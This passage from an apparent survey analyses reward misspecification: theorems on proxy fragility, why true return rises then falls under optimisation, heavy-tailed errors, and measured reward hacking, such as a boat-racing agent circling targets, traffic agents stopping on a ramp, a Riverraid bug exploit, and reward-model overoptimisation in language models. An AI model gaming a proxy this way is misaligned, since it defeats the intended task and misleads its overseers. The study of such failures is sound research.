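The argument depends heavily on that second assumption. Suppose instead that a cell contains a million outcomes, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is then 63 per cent. With the other numbers from the toy case, the bound drops from 2.3 million bits to fewer than 4. Large, varied cells are common in practice. The cell "the grid works all year", for example, contains a huge number of histories, and a capable agent could probably produce one of them even if it couldn't produce a particular one.

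The assumption of certainty also matters. Suppose each outcome includes a log with 20 random bits that nobody cares about. Then no agent can produce a particular outcome with probability above about one in a million. But if a cell includes every version of the log, the random bits don't make the cell harder to reach.

The extension therefore doesn't answer the worry about generalisation. With a bound of 4 bits, the theorem would no longer show that a safe proxy is hard to write, though it could still be hard. To show that a safe proxy requires many bits, Marklund and colleagues would need evidence that even broad classes of similar outcomes are rarely attainable, or that people's values vary unpredictably between many such classes.

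### What the results assume and how bad an outcome they prove

| Result | Main assumptions | Proxies covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, Theorem 2 | Every attribute uses resources, compactness, a low enough bound | Every proxy that omits an attribute | True value at or below any chosen level |
| Neth, Minimal Balance | Every attribute uses resources, the optimiser converges, no true optimum minimises everything omitted | Every omission that meets the condition | Positive regret of unknown size |
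| Neth, Actual Balance | The same resource and convergence assumptions, a start better than any state without $k$ | Every omission that meets the condition | Worse than the start |
| Cross and colleagues, continuous version | A test on randomly drawn states | At least one proxy that passes | The lowest true value |
| Cross and colleagues, trade-offs | A bounded feasible set | At least one proxy that mentions everything | The lowest true value on the frontier |
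| Marklund and colleagues | Independent rewards, outcomes hard to attain | Every proxy with too little information | Average true reward below the threshold |

In the table, "without $k$" means with $k$ at its lower bound.

The fragility theorems describe the worst outcomes, but they apply to only some of the proxies that pass a test. They show that passing the test doesn't guarantee a good proxy, but a designer can't infer from them that a particular proxy is bad. The information bound applies to every proxy below a certain size, but only on average, so a short proxy may still work well for a particular true reward and environment.

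Neth's conditions lead to weaker conclusions that are easier to apply. A designer who knows what a proxy omits can compare the present with the best feasible world in which the omitted things are at their lowest. If the present is better, and the assumptions about resources and convergence hold, optimising the proxy fully will make things worse. This comparison requires some knowledge of true value, but far less than writing down the true reward would. It doesn't show when the decline will begin, because true value may rise for a long time first or fall from the first step.

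## Why true return often rises and then falls

In the recommendation feed, true value rose while the optimiser used up spare attention, and eventually fell as it took more and more from what the proxy omitted. Many training runs show the same rise and fall even though no resource is obviously limited. A geometric explanation concerns the limits on what a policy can do. A statistical explanation is that a search for high scores tends to find options that the proxy overrates.

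### A turn at the boundary

Karwowski and colleagues explain this geometrically. Each policy is a point in the polytope of occupancy measures, and each reward has a direction in that polytope along which its return rises fastest. If the proxy's direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, a step along it raises both returns. An optimiser that starts inside the polytope and follows the steepest increase in proxy return therefore raises true return at first.

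Eventually the path hits the boundary and turns to follow it in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, which is the proxy's projection onto that boundary. If this new direction is more than 90 degrees from the true reward's, true return falls.

Suppose the school trains its tutoring program on pupils' ratings, which are 4 for a week of lecturing, 3 for practising and 0 for repeating. The true values are still 2, 5 and 1 new skills, and the angle between the two rewards is 60 degrees. The program starts by dividing its time equally among the three. It then follows the steepest path to higher ratings, which at first means replacing repeating with a lot of lecturing and a little practising. By the time repeating reaches zero, the program lectures 57 per cent of the time and true return has risen from 26.7 to 32.9. After that, the program can raise the rating only by replacing practising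 with lecturing, which lowers true return to 20 by the time it only lectures.

The table compares this proxy with two from earlier examples. The numbers in brackets are the weekly rewards for lecturing, practising and repeating.

| Proxy | Angle to true reward | True return at the start | At the boundary | At the proxy's optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better test (2, 3, 1) | 16° | 26.7 | 40 | 50 |
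| Pupils' rating (4, 3, 0) | 60° | 26.7 | 32.9 | 20 |
| Correct answers (8, 12, 30) | 124° | 26.7 | 16.2 | 10 |

A smaller angle between the proxy and the true reward makes a fall rarer, because true return can fall after the turn only if that angle is larger than the one between the proxy and the line pointing straight out of the boundary. For the better test, the second angle is 30 degrees, so true return cannot fall there with a proxy 16 degrees from the true reward. For the pupils' rating, this condition rules out a fall only if the rating is within 14 degrees of the true reward.

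More optimisation pressure makes true return more likely to fall because the path hits one boundary after another, and the proxy gained per unit of distance never increases. In the rating example, this gain drops from 2.9 to 0.7. Late in training, the path runs almost at right angles to the proxy's direction, so even a true reward close to the proxy may be falling. This is only a tendency, because true return can recover after a later turn.

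A small change in the proxy can abruptly change the final true return. The school could gradually change its proxy from new skills to pupils' ratings. While the angle is below 46 degrees, the program ends up practising and true return rises all the way to 50. Just above 46 degrees, the path turns the other way at the boundary and true return ends at 20. Karwowski and colleagues show the same kind of jump in a problem with two states and two actions.

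Steepest ascent is an idealisation that most training methods probably follow roughly, though their real paths cut across its corners. When training includes a gradually shrinking bonus for acting randomly, true return in the rating example peaks at 29.7 instead of 32.9 before falling to 20.

### How often true return fell in random problems

To find out how common such falls are, Karwowski and colleagues generated many small worlds. Some were grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, some with a cliff the agent could slip off. Others were trees, or had up to 512 states with random transitions. The team varied the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.99.

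Each world had a true reward $R$ and an unrelated reward $R'$, both drawn at random, mostly from uniform distributions, with a random share of the values set to zero. Ten proxies blended the two as $(1-t)R + tR'$, with $t$ between 0 and 1. Two random rewards are nearly at right angles when there are many states, so the proxies ranged from very close to the true reward to almost unrelated to it. Training on each proxy at 27 levels of optimisation pressure, with two training methods, gave 30,400 data points.

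True return dropped from its peak in 19.3 per cent of cases, and most of the drops were small. In a follow-up on worlds with random transitions, a line fitted to the results gave an average drop of at most about 3 per cent of the range of true return, even for a proxy at right angles to the true reward.

The follow-up weakly supports the geometric account. Drops in true return tended to be larger for proxies at larger angles from the true reward, but the correlation was 0.29, so the angle accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation. True return also tended to peak later for closer proxies, with a correlation of −0.34 between distance and the position of the peak. Agents with lower discount factors had slightly smaller drops. The number of states made no significant difference, so this result does not obviously depend on using small worlds.

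Regret can be large even when true return never falls during training. Suppose the tutoring program starts from a base policy that repeats 90 per cent of the time, lectures 10 per cent and never practises. If the school trains it on the pupils' rating and penalises departures from the base policy, it will move steadily from repeating to lecturing. True return rises from 11 to 20 without falling, but the regret at the end is still 30.

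The 19.3 per cent also depends on how the rewards were made. Blending in a random reward spreads the error over every state without any pattern, whereas a designer's errors are usually systematic, such as a missing feature or a measure that people can game. Designed proxies may be much closer to the true reward than these were, or their errors may be easier to exploit. The experiment shows that overoptimisation can happen without a badly chosen proxy or an unusual world, but 19.3 per cent isn't an estimate of how often it happens in practice.

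### Selection on error

One explanation is statistical. Every proxy score is the true value plus an error, so an option can score highly because it is good or because it is overrated. The highest-scoring options are usually a bit of both, and overestimates are more common among them than among options in general. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth.

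An example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* uses best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a language model writes $n$ answers and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score. There are three possible answers. The model writes the first 49 per cent of the time, and that answer has a true value of 0.9 and a proxy score of 0.62. The second is equally likely, with a true value of 0.6 and a proxy score of 0.48. The third appears only 2 per cent of the time and has the lowest true value, 0.4, but the highest proxy score, 0.64.

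The correlation between score and true value is 0.88 under the base policy, so the proxy looks good. With a single sample, the average true value is 0.743. With four, it rises to 0.844, mainly because the best answer is usually chosen over the second-best. With 100 samples, the worst answer appears 87 per cent of the time and is chosen whenever it appears, so the average falls to 0.47.

Selection on error doesn't always make true value fall, though. Suppose the true value and the error are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 4 and 1. On average, four fifths of a score's excess over the mean then reflects true value. An option that scores 10 points above average is worth 8 more than average, and one that scores 20 above average is worth 16 more. The overestimate grows with the score, but so does the expected true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign. Among the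 options above a rising threshold, the correlation between proxy and true value tends to zero, but the expected true value keeps increasing.

### Heavy-tailed errors

When errors are independent, their effect on true return depends on how common very large errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines a heavy tail as one that shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The normal distribution has a light tail, and a power law has a heavy one.

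Suppose each option has a true value $V$ of 0 or 1, with equal probability, and an independent error $X$. If we keep only options with a proxy score of at least $t$, their average true value is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid V+X \ge t] = \frac{P(X \ge t-1)}{P(X \ge t-1) + P(X \ge t)}.$$

The table compares a normal error with a standard deviation of 1, an exponential error with a mean of 1, and a power-law error that exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$ for $x$ of 1 or more.

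| Lowest score kept | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 10 | over 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 100 | over 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

With a power-law error, an option that scores 100 almost certainly has an enormous error, and a true value of 1 instead of 0 makes it only 3 per cent likelier to reach that score. With a normal error, an option worth 1 is nearly 15,000 times as likely to reach a score of 10 as one worth 0. (Hardly any option gets that far, however. About one in 840 scores 10 or more with the power-law error, against fewer than one in $10^{19}$ with the normal one.)

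Kwa and colleagues prove general versions of both results. If the error is independent of the true value and has a heavy tail, and the true value has a sufficiently lighter one, selecting ever higher scores brings the average true value back to its level without selection. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found the same three shapes. When the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its expected value levels off with exponential errors, but rises and then falls sharply with power-law errors. When the goal and error are both normally distributed, the expected value rises steadily.

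In the power-law case, they find that true return starts to fall when the share of options kept is about as small as the ratio of the error's standard deviation to the goal's. Even a correlation of 0.99 between proxy and goal corresponds to a ratio of 0.14, so keeping fewer than the top 14 per cent may reduce true return. The fall can start much later if the goal also has a heavy tail.

Heavy tails also weaken the usual penalty on Kullback–Leibler divergence from a base policy. Suppose the base policy's chance of a proxy score above $x$ is $1/x^3$, and true value lies between 0 and 1. A new policy could score above a million once in 100,000 answers, while the base policy does so once in $10^{18}$. This would raise the average proxy score by at least 10 with a divergence of only about 0.0003, and change the average true value by at most 0.00001. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart",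 though they note that training may well find a different policy.

There is little evidence so far that reward models for language have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues tested two open models and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous result on random text. They also searched for text with unusually high scores, but the best they found was so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would add only about 0.02 to the average score at a divergence of 13. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) likewise describes common open reward models as often approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts, and its experiments add heavy tails artificially.

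### Errors that depend on the true value

If a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, true return shouldn't fall, yet researchers have measured falls in language models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors aren't independent. Whatever makes a reward model overrate an answer may also make the answer worse.

Majka and El-Mhamdi extend the normal case to allow for this. Let $a$ be the variance of the goal, $b$ the variance of the error and $c$ their covariance. For a high threshold $m$,

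$$\mathbb{E}[\text{goal} \mid \text{proxy} > m] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\, m.$$

They assume that the goal varies more than the error, $a > b$, which makes the fraction positive. If instead $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = -1.5$, the fraction is −0.25. Options that score 10 above average on the proxy are then 2.5 below average on the goal, because the proxy overrates bad options so strongly that they outscore good ones. With normal distributions, the expected goal is a straight-line function of the proxy score, so it either rises throughout or falls throughout. It can rise and then fall only if the error behaves differently at high scores.

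In a footnote, Kwa and colleagues give an example where the proxy's error depends on true value. True value has a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is exact except for options with a true value between −1 and 1, where it has a large, normally distributed error. Very high scores then come almost entirely from these mediocre options. They give the limit of the average true value as 0, but it should be 1, because the better of these options are more likely to reach a high score. Their point still stands, since the average would have grown without limit if the error had been independent of true value.

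In Majka and El-Mhamdi's other example, the goal is at least 0 and averages 1, and the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where the goal is smallest. Selecting on the proxy now drives the expected goal to 0, its lowest possible value, instead of back to its average. If the chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^2$, options with a proxy value above 100 have an expected goal of about 0.0001. With a lighter tail of $1/x^3$, the expected goal is about 0.000001. The lighter tail is worse because, in their example, it means an error of a given size occurs only when the goal is even smaller.

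El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that optimising a proxy may do unlimited damage to the true goal. They construct a case in which the proxy's error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, but has a heavier tail at lower values. As selection on the proxy gets stronger, the expected value of the goal keeps falling.

They also simulate a recommender system whose users' tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The measure underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the algorithm that scored highest on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best candidate scored 56,539.

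### Rare errors and common errors

True return sometimes falls from the first step. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) compares two proxies for the same five outputs. True return rises and then falls under one proxy, but falls from the start under the other.

| Output | Base probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
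| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The base policy has an average true reward of 0.3085. Wahi weights each base probability by $e^{\lambda \tilde{R}}$, which has the same effect as a Kullback–Leibler penalty that weakens as $\lambda$ rises.

Under proxy A, true reward climbs to about 0.67 at $\lambda = 6$ and falls to 0.40 at $\lambda = 20$. At first, the worthless output a loses probability, mostly to the best output, c, whose share rises from 16 to 55 per cent. As $\lambda$ increases further, probability shifts from c to d and e, which together have 80 per cent by $\lambda = 20$. Under best-of-$n$ sampling, true reward similarly peaks at 0.68 with eight samples, then falls towards 0.10 as $n$ grows and e is selected almost every time.

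Under proxy B, true reward falls immediately. Both proxies badly overrate some poor outputs, but A's large errors are on outputs that the base policy produces only 4 per cent of the time, while B's is on the one it produces half the time. We can express the difference as a covariance. As $\lambda$ rises, the average true reward changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \operatorname{Cov}(R, \tilde{R}),$$

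with the covariance taken under the current policy. Under the base policy, the correlation between true reward and proxy is 0.93 for A and −0.43 for B. Under A, it drops as d and e become more common, and true reward peaks when it reaches zero.

Testing on outputs from the base policy would easily catch the error in B, which averages 0.46 in absolute value, compared with only 0.05 for A. When errors are rare at first, true return can also improve early on, which makes the proxy look successful.

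Limiting the search doesn't reliably help. Wahi also tries a restricted family of distributions, as a stand-in for changing a model's prompt. Under A, the restricted search ends at a true reward of 0.603 because it can't concentrate entirely on e. Under B, it can still favour a, and ends at a true reward of 0.042.

Khalaf and colleagues try to predict the shape of the curve from the true rewards of the outputs with the lowest and highest proxy scores. If true reward rises with proxy score among the lowest-scoring outputs and falls with it among the highest-scoring, they expect the curve to rise and then fall. Both of Wahi's proxies have this pattern, but the curve for B does not rise. The best-of-$n$ formula also works for fractional $n$, and under B it peaks below $n = 1$, so the base policy ($n = 1$) is already past the peak.

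They also state that true return can have at most one turning point under best-of-$n$ sampling for any bounded true reward, but it can have more. Suppose five groups of outputs, ordered from lowest to highest proxy score, have probabilities of 0.369, 0.3, 0.3, 0.03 and 0.001 and true rewards of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0. The average true reward is 0.33 with one sample, 0.37 with two, 0.25 with seven and 0.86 with 100, and then it falls towards 0. A single peak is guaranteed if true reward rises and then falls as the proxy score increases. Otherwise, a designer who sees true return start to fall can't assume it will keep falling.

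## Losses measured in games, driving and simulated control

Random rewards and small worked examples show that true return can fall, but not how much it falls under rewards that people write for real tasks. Researchers have mostly studied the size of that loss in games and simulators.

### A boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an early and much-cited case. CoastRunners is a boat-racing game whose players normally try to finish the course quickly. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress. OpenAI assumed the points would reflect good racing and trained an agent to maximise them. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored 20 per cent more on average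 than human players.

The agent's 20 per cent gain over human players is in the proxy. OpenAI doesn't report a true score for the agent or the players, so we can't work out the size of the loss from the human baseline. If the true reward is 1 for finishing and 0 otherwise, a boat that never leaves the lagoon loses all of that reward. DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward that isn't based on a potential, like the progress bonus that made the bicycle-riding agent go in circles.

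*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced a set of small worlds, including the tomato-watering task, that make the loss measurable. Some of these worlds have a visible reward for training and a separate performance function for evaluation. Two standard agents learned to raise the visible reward but did poorly on the performance function. This is unsurprising because the worlds were designed to make the two differ, and neither agent had any way to deal with the difference.

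### Nine proxies in four simulators

Pan and colleagues applied the same idea to more realistic problems. In one simulator, the agent drives a few of the cars on a highway. In another, it raises or lowers COVID-19 restrictions each day in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In a third, it gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes every five minutes. The fourth is the Atari game Riverraid, in which the agent flies a plane over a river and shoots enemies.

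The researchers built nine proxies for these simulators and trained neural networks of different sizes on each. The largest networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. The table shows whether true reward fell as the networks grew, and whether the fall came with a sudden change in behaviour.

| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
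| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
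| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

Pan and colleagues compare each network only with others trained on the same proxy. They didn't train any on the true reward, so the regret can't be calculated from their results. A bad proxy can still get a "no" in the table, because true reward doesn't fall as networks get larger if small and large networks do equally badly.

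The shooting penalty in Riverraid looks harmless, though. The proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks shot less but flew better, so they survived longer and collected points for passing checkpoints. Some agents, however, exploited a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without firing.

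In the glucose task, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues base the true reward on the expected cost to a patient with little money. They price an emergency visit at 1,350 dollars and a unit of insulin at 0.32 dollars, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. The larger networks cost more overall, so they must have used more than 4,200 extra units for each visit they avoided. Whether this is a loss depends on the patient, and many would pay the extra cost to lower their risk.

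### How average speed led to a blocked on-ramp

In one of the traffic tasks, cars from an on-ramp have to join a busy highway. Most cars follow a standard model of human driving, in which they go as fast as they can but slow down when they get too close to the car in front. The agent controls the acceleration of the remaining cars. It receives the position and speed of each car it controls and of the cars directly in front of and behind it.

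In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) use a true reward for this simulator that combines commute time and acceleration, each with a weight of 1, and the headway between cars, with a weight of 0.1. Their proxy has the same weights but replaces commute time with average speed.

Pan and colleagues found that small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly, while larger networks learned to stop their cars on the ramp and never merge. Stopping raised the average speed, because the many cars on the highway no longer slowed for the few joining, but it also raised the average commute time, because the people in the stopped cars were stuck.

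For example, suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and 2 on the ramp. If the two merge, the highway cars might average 26 metres per second and the merging cars 20, for an overall average of 25.5. If the two stay on the ramp, the highway cars might reach 30, which raises the overall average to 27.3 even though two cars aren't moving. A stopped car counts as zero in the average speed however long it waits, but its commute time keeps growing.

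One of the researchers used true reward to label 23 policies trained on this proxy as clearly acceptable or clearly problematic, and 7 were problematic. Their example of an acceptable policy was a network with only four hidden units. Behaviour changed suddenly as networks grew, possibly because merging and stopping are separate strategies and the proxy favours nothing in between. Extrapolating from the smaller networks would have given a designer little warning of the change.

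Whether the sudden change in the pandemic task is a loss is more debatable. Larger networks tightened restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a loss because restrictions are unpopular when the public can't yet see many infections. In Liu and colleagues' version of the rewards, the true reward gives this unpopularity a weight of 10, the same as infections, and the proxy leaves it out. A health official might still prefer the larger networks' policy.

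### Longer training and finer control

Larger networks are not always more capable, so Pan and colleagues also varied the amount of training, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its information. With the Riverraid proxy that gives smooth movement too little weight, longer training first raised true reward and then lowered it. (The table has a "no" for this proxy, presumably because it goes by network size.)

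"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" reports two experiments that made agents more capable. In the traffic simulator, the agent's chosen acceleration was rounded to multiples of a fixed amount, and shrinking that amount gave the agent finer control. In the pandemic simulator, testing more of the population gave the agent better data on infections. Both changes lowered true reward, though only slightly in the pandemic simulator, while proxy reward stayed about the same, so the agents didn't give up true reward for a higher proxy score. It seems more likely that many policies had nearly the same proxy score, and that the extra capability led training to one with lower true reward.

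Losses occurred even when the proxy seemed related to the goal. In the tasks where Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward, it was usually positive, although lower after training than near the start. It was negative only for average speed at the merge.

### The same simulators with a policy trained on the true reward

In three of the simulators, Laidlaw and colleagues later trained some policies on the proxy and others on the true reward, and compared both with a base policy, a comparison that had been missing. In traffic, the proxy is average speed and the base policy is a model of human driving. In the pandemic, the proxy omits political cost. In the glucose task, the proxy is the cost of insulin and the true reward is the patient's health, the reverse of what Pan and colleagues chose. The table gives the median true return over five training runs with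 no penalty for departing from the base policy.

| Simulator | Base policy | Trained on proxy | Trained on true reward | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 | 56.5 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 | 26.9 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 | 555.6 |

These estimates are probably a little low, like the one for the tomato-watering task, but most of the regret in each simulator comes from the proxy-trained policy doing worse than the base policy. In traffic, training on the true reward gained 1.35 over human-like driving, while training on the proxy lost 55.1, about 41 times as much. The loss was 18 times the gain in the glucose task and 1.8 times the gain in the pandemic task.

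These losses are very large, but they aren't typical of proxies in general. Laidlaw and colleagues picked tasks that earlier work had already presented as examples of reward hacking. Pan and colleagues, who built a broader set, found no fall in true reward for four of nine proxies, and most of the falls in Karwowski and colleagues' random environments were small. Studying hand-picked proxies therefore probably makes large losses look more common than they are. To estimate how often they occur, we would need a sample of rewards that people wrote for their own purposes.

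### Rewards in published driving research

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined the rewards in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, including every such paper they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. For nine of these rewards, they could compare the return of a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with that of a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the car that crashed a higher return.

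The other two rewards ranked this pair correctly but still allowed far too much risk. Suppose a completed trip has a return of 100, staying parked 0 and a crash halfway −100. An agent that maximises expected return will drive whenever it is more likely to arrive than to crash. A crash would need a return of −10 million for the agent to drive only if it could complete 100,000 trips per crash.

By this test, none of the nine rewards demanded safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would have approved a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as that. (One of the nine came from a racing game, so real-world standards don't apply to it.)

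Small crash penalties are useful early in training, because an agent that is still learning crashes often and a huge penalty could teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves.

They found errors in how rewards rank drives, but they didn't train any policies, so they didn't measure losses of true return. A reward that ranks a crash above staying parked may still rank a completed trip above both. An agent that could always drive safely would then complete the trip safely, and the error would not lower its true return. The error would matter in a storm, for example, when the car should stay parked but the reward makes even a small chance of arriving worth the risk of a crash.

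At least 13 of the 19 rewards also included hints about how to drive, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. One of the papers reported that its cars didn't follow the best path, partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track, but it gave no figure for the loss.

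Knox and colleagues found no failure as spectacular as the boat's. They suspect that the designers had already noticed such failures and adjusted their rewards. All eight teams that described their design process said they had changed the reward by trial and error until the agent behaved well enough. Published rewards may therefore understate how often a first attempt fails.

### Rewards written by experts

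Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched people write rewards for a task with a known true reward. An agent spends 200 steps moving around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The true reward is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. Each person sets four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

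Thirty people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. To test directly whether regret was zero, Booth and colleagues then computed a nearly optimal policy for each submitted reward and compared its true return with that of a nearly optimal policy for the true reward. Five of the 30 rewards failed when food and water were as close together as possible, and 16 failed when they were as far apart as possible.

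The researchers report how many rewards failed but not how much true return each one lost. In at least one case, all of it was lost. A participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and gave that state a reward of 1, with 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. If the food is nine steps from the water, then, ignoring discounting, an agent earns about 2.7 on the way to the food, 10 from eating until it gets thirsty again and −9 on the way back, for a total of 3.7 over 28 steps. Staying at the water and drinking for 28 steps earns 8.4, so the optimal policy under this reward is to drink forever, which earns a true return of zero.

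Most participants (83 per cent) ranked the states in this way, and only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up over time. They could have avoided the problem by using the true reward unchanged, which every algorithm on offer could learn from, but 97 per cent added something to it. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) reports a similar preference in a lunar-landing game, where 10 of 11 participants chose rewards that give frequent feedback over sparse ones.

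A reward with no regret at its optimum can still do badly in training. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by the true return the agents collected. When they changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the rewards again, the rank correlation between the two orders was between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 would mean the orders were identical. When they compared four algorithms on 107 rewards, the correlation ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

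Some of this disagreement is noise. With one reward, one algorithm achieved 232,055 well-fed steps over 5,000 episodes and another achieved only 107. Booth and colleagues had picked out this reward because the difference was so large. When they repeated the test with 30 new runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, a much less extreme but still large difference.

They conclude that 68 per cent of the participants they could assess had overfitted their reward to their choice of algorithm or settings. This figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. A participant counted as overfitting if any earlier reward of theirs beat their final choice by 20,000 well-fed steps, or only 4 steps per 200-step episode, on at least one of three standard algorithms. The test also ignored which algorithm the participant had chosen. Because the rankings vary so much between algorithms, an earlier reward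 could easily score higher on one of the three without any overfitting. Some differences were large, however. One participant abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 with one of the algorithms and submitted one that scored 1,031.

### Rewards written by language models

Researchers have since automated much of this trial and error. A language model writes a reward as a short program, a policy trains on it, and the model revises the program based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such systems on simulated control tasks. The systems must write their rewards from scratch, and the benchmark's measure of success stands in for the true reward.

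In one round of a button-pressing task, the model wrote eight reward functions, and each was used to train a separate policy for a million steps. The best policy succeeded 89 per cent of the time and the worst never did. A common approach is to keep the best reward function and discard the others, so a bad first attempt wastes little more than computing time. This works only if the measure used to choose between them is sound.

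For some tasks, a benchmark's reward is a poor measure of whether a robot has done what was intended. In one study, two of the researchers watched clips of trained policies and judged whether each had completed its task and whether it had done so in the way they expected. Of 67 policies trained to control a humanoid robot, nine earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's reward, but the raters found all nine unnatural because the robots flailed when they were supposed to walk or crawl. The researchers then wrote simple controllers by hand that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these earned about as much. The raters' judgements of task completion correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark score for simple robot-arm tasks, but at only 0.26 for the humanoid.

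The study is small, with only two raters, both of them authors, and a robot that flails forward at the right speed may be good enough for some purposes. The harm is clearer in another task, where a robot scratches a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons of force, about the weight of 300 kilograms. For a task like this, regret measured against a policy trained on the benchmark's reward would leave out the injury, so that policy would be a poor stand-in for the true optimum.

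## Losses measured in language models and coding agents

Researchers studying language models don't have the exact true reward that a simulator provides, so they usually measure losses against a larger reward model. For coding agents, which are language models that write, run and correct programs, researchers use hidden tests or ask experienced programmers to check the work.

### A reward model in place of people

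The standard design comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences, as the true reward. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They then fitted smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90,000 of these labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the language model's gold score.

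They optimised either by best-of-$n$ sampling or by reinforcement learning, and measured the distance $d$ from the base policy as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For best-of-$n$, the divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. Two simple curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

Here $R$ is the average gold score, on a scale where the base policy scores 0 and gold scores have a standard deviation of 1. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ determines how much the proxy's errors lower it later.

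Suppose that $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-$n$. The gold score reaches its maximum of $\alpha^2/4\beta = 1$ at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2$, which corresponds to choosing from about 147 answers. (The distance at the maximum is $\alpha/2\beta$, although a caption in the paper gives this as the maximum score.) The table compares this curve with the gold scores that would result from using the gold model to choose from the same answers, if their gold scores were independent and normally distributed.

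| Answers to choose from | Distance $d$ | Gold score if the proxy chooses | Gold score if the gold model chooses | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 1.54 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 | 2.51 | 1.51 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 3.24 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 | 3.85 | 3.04 |

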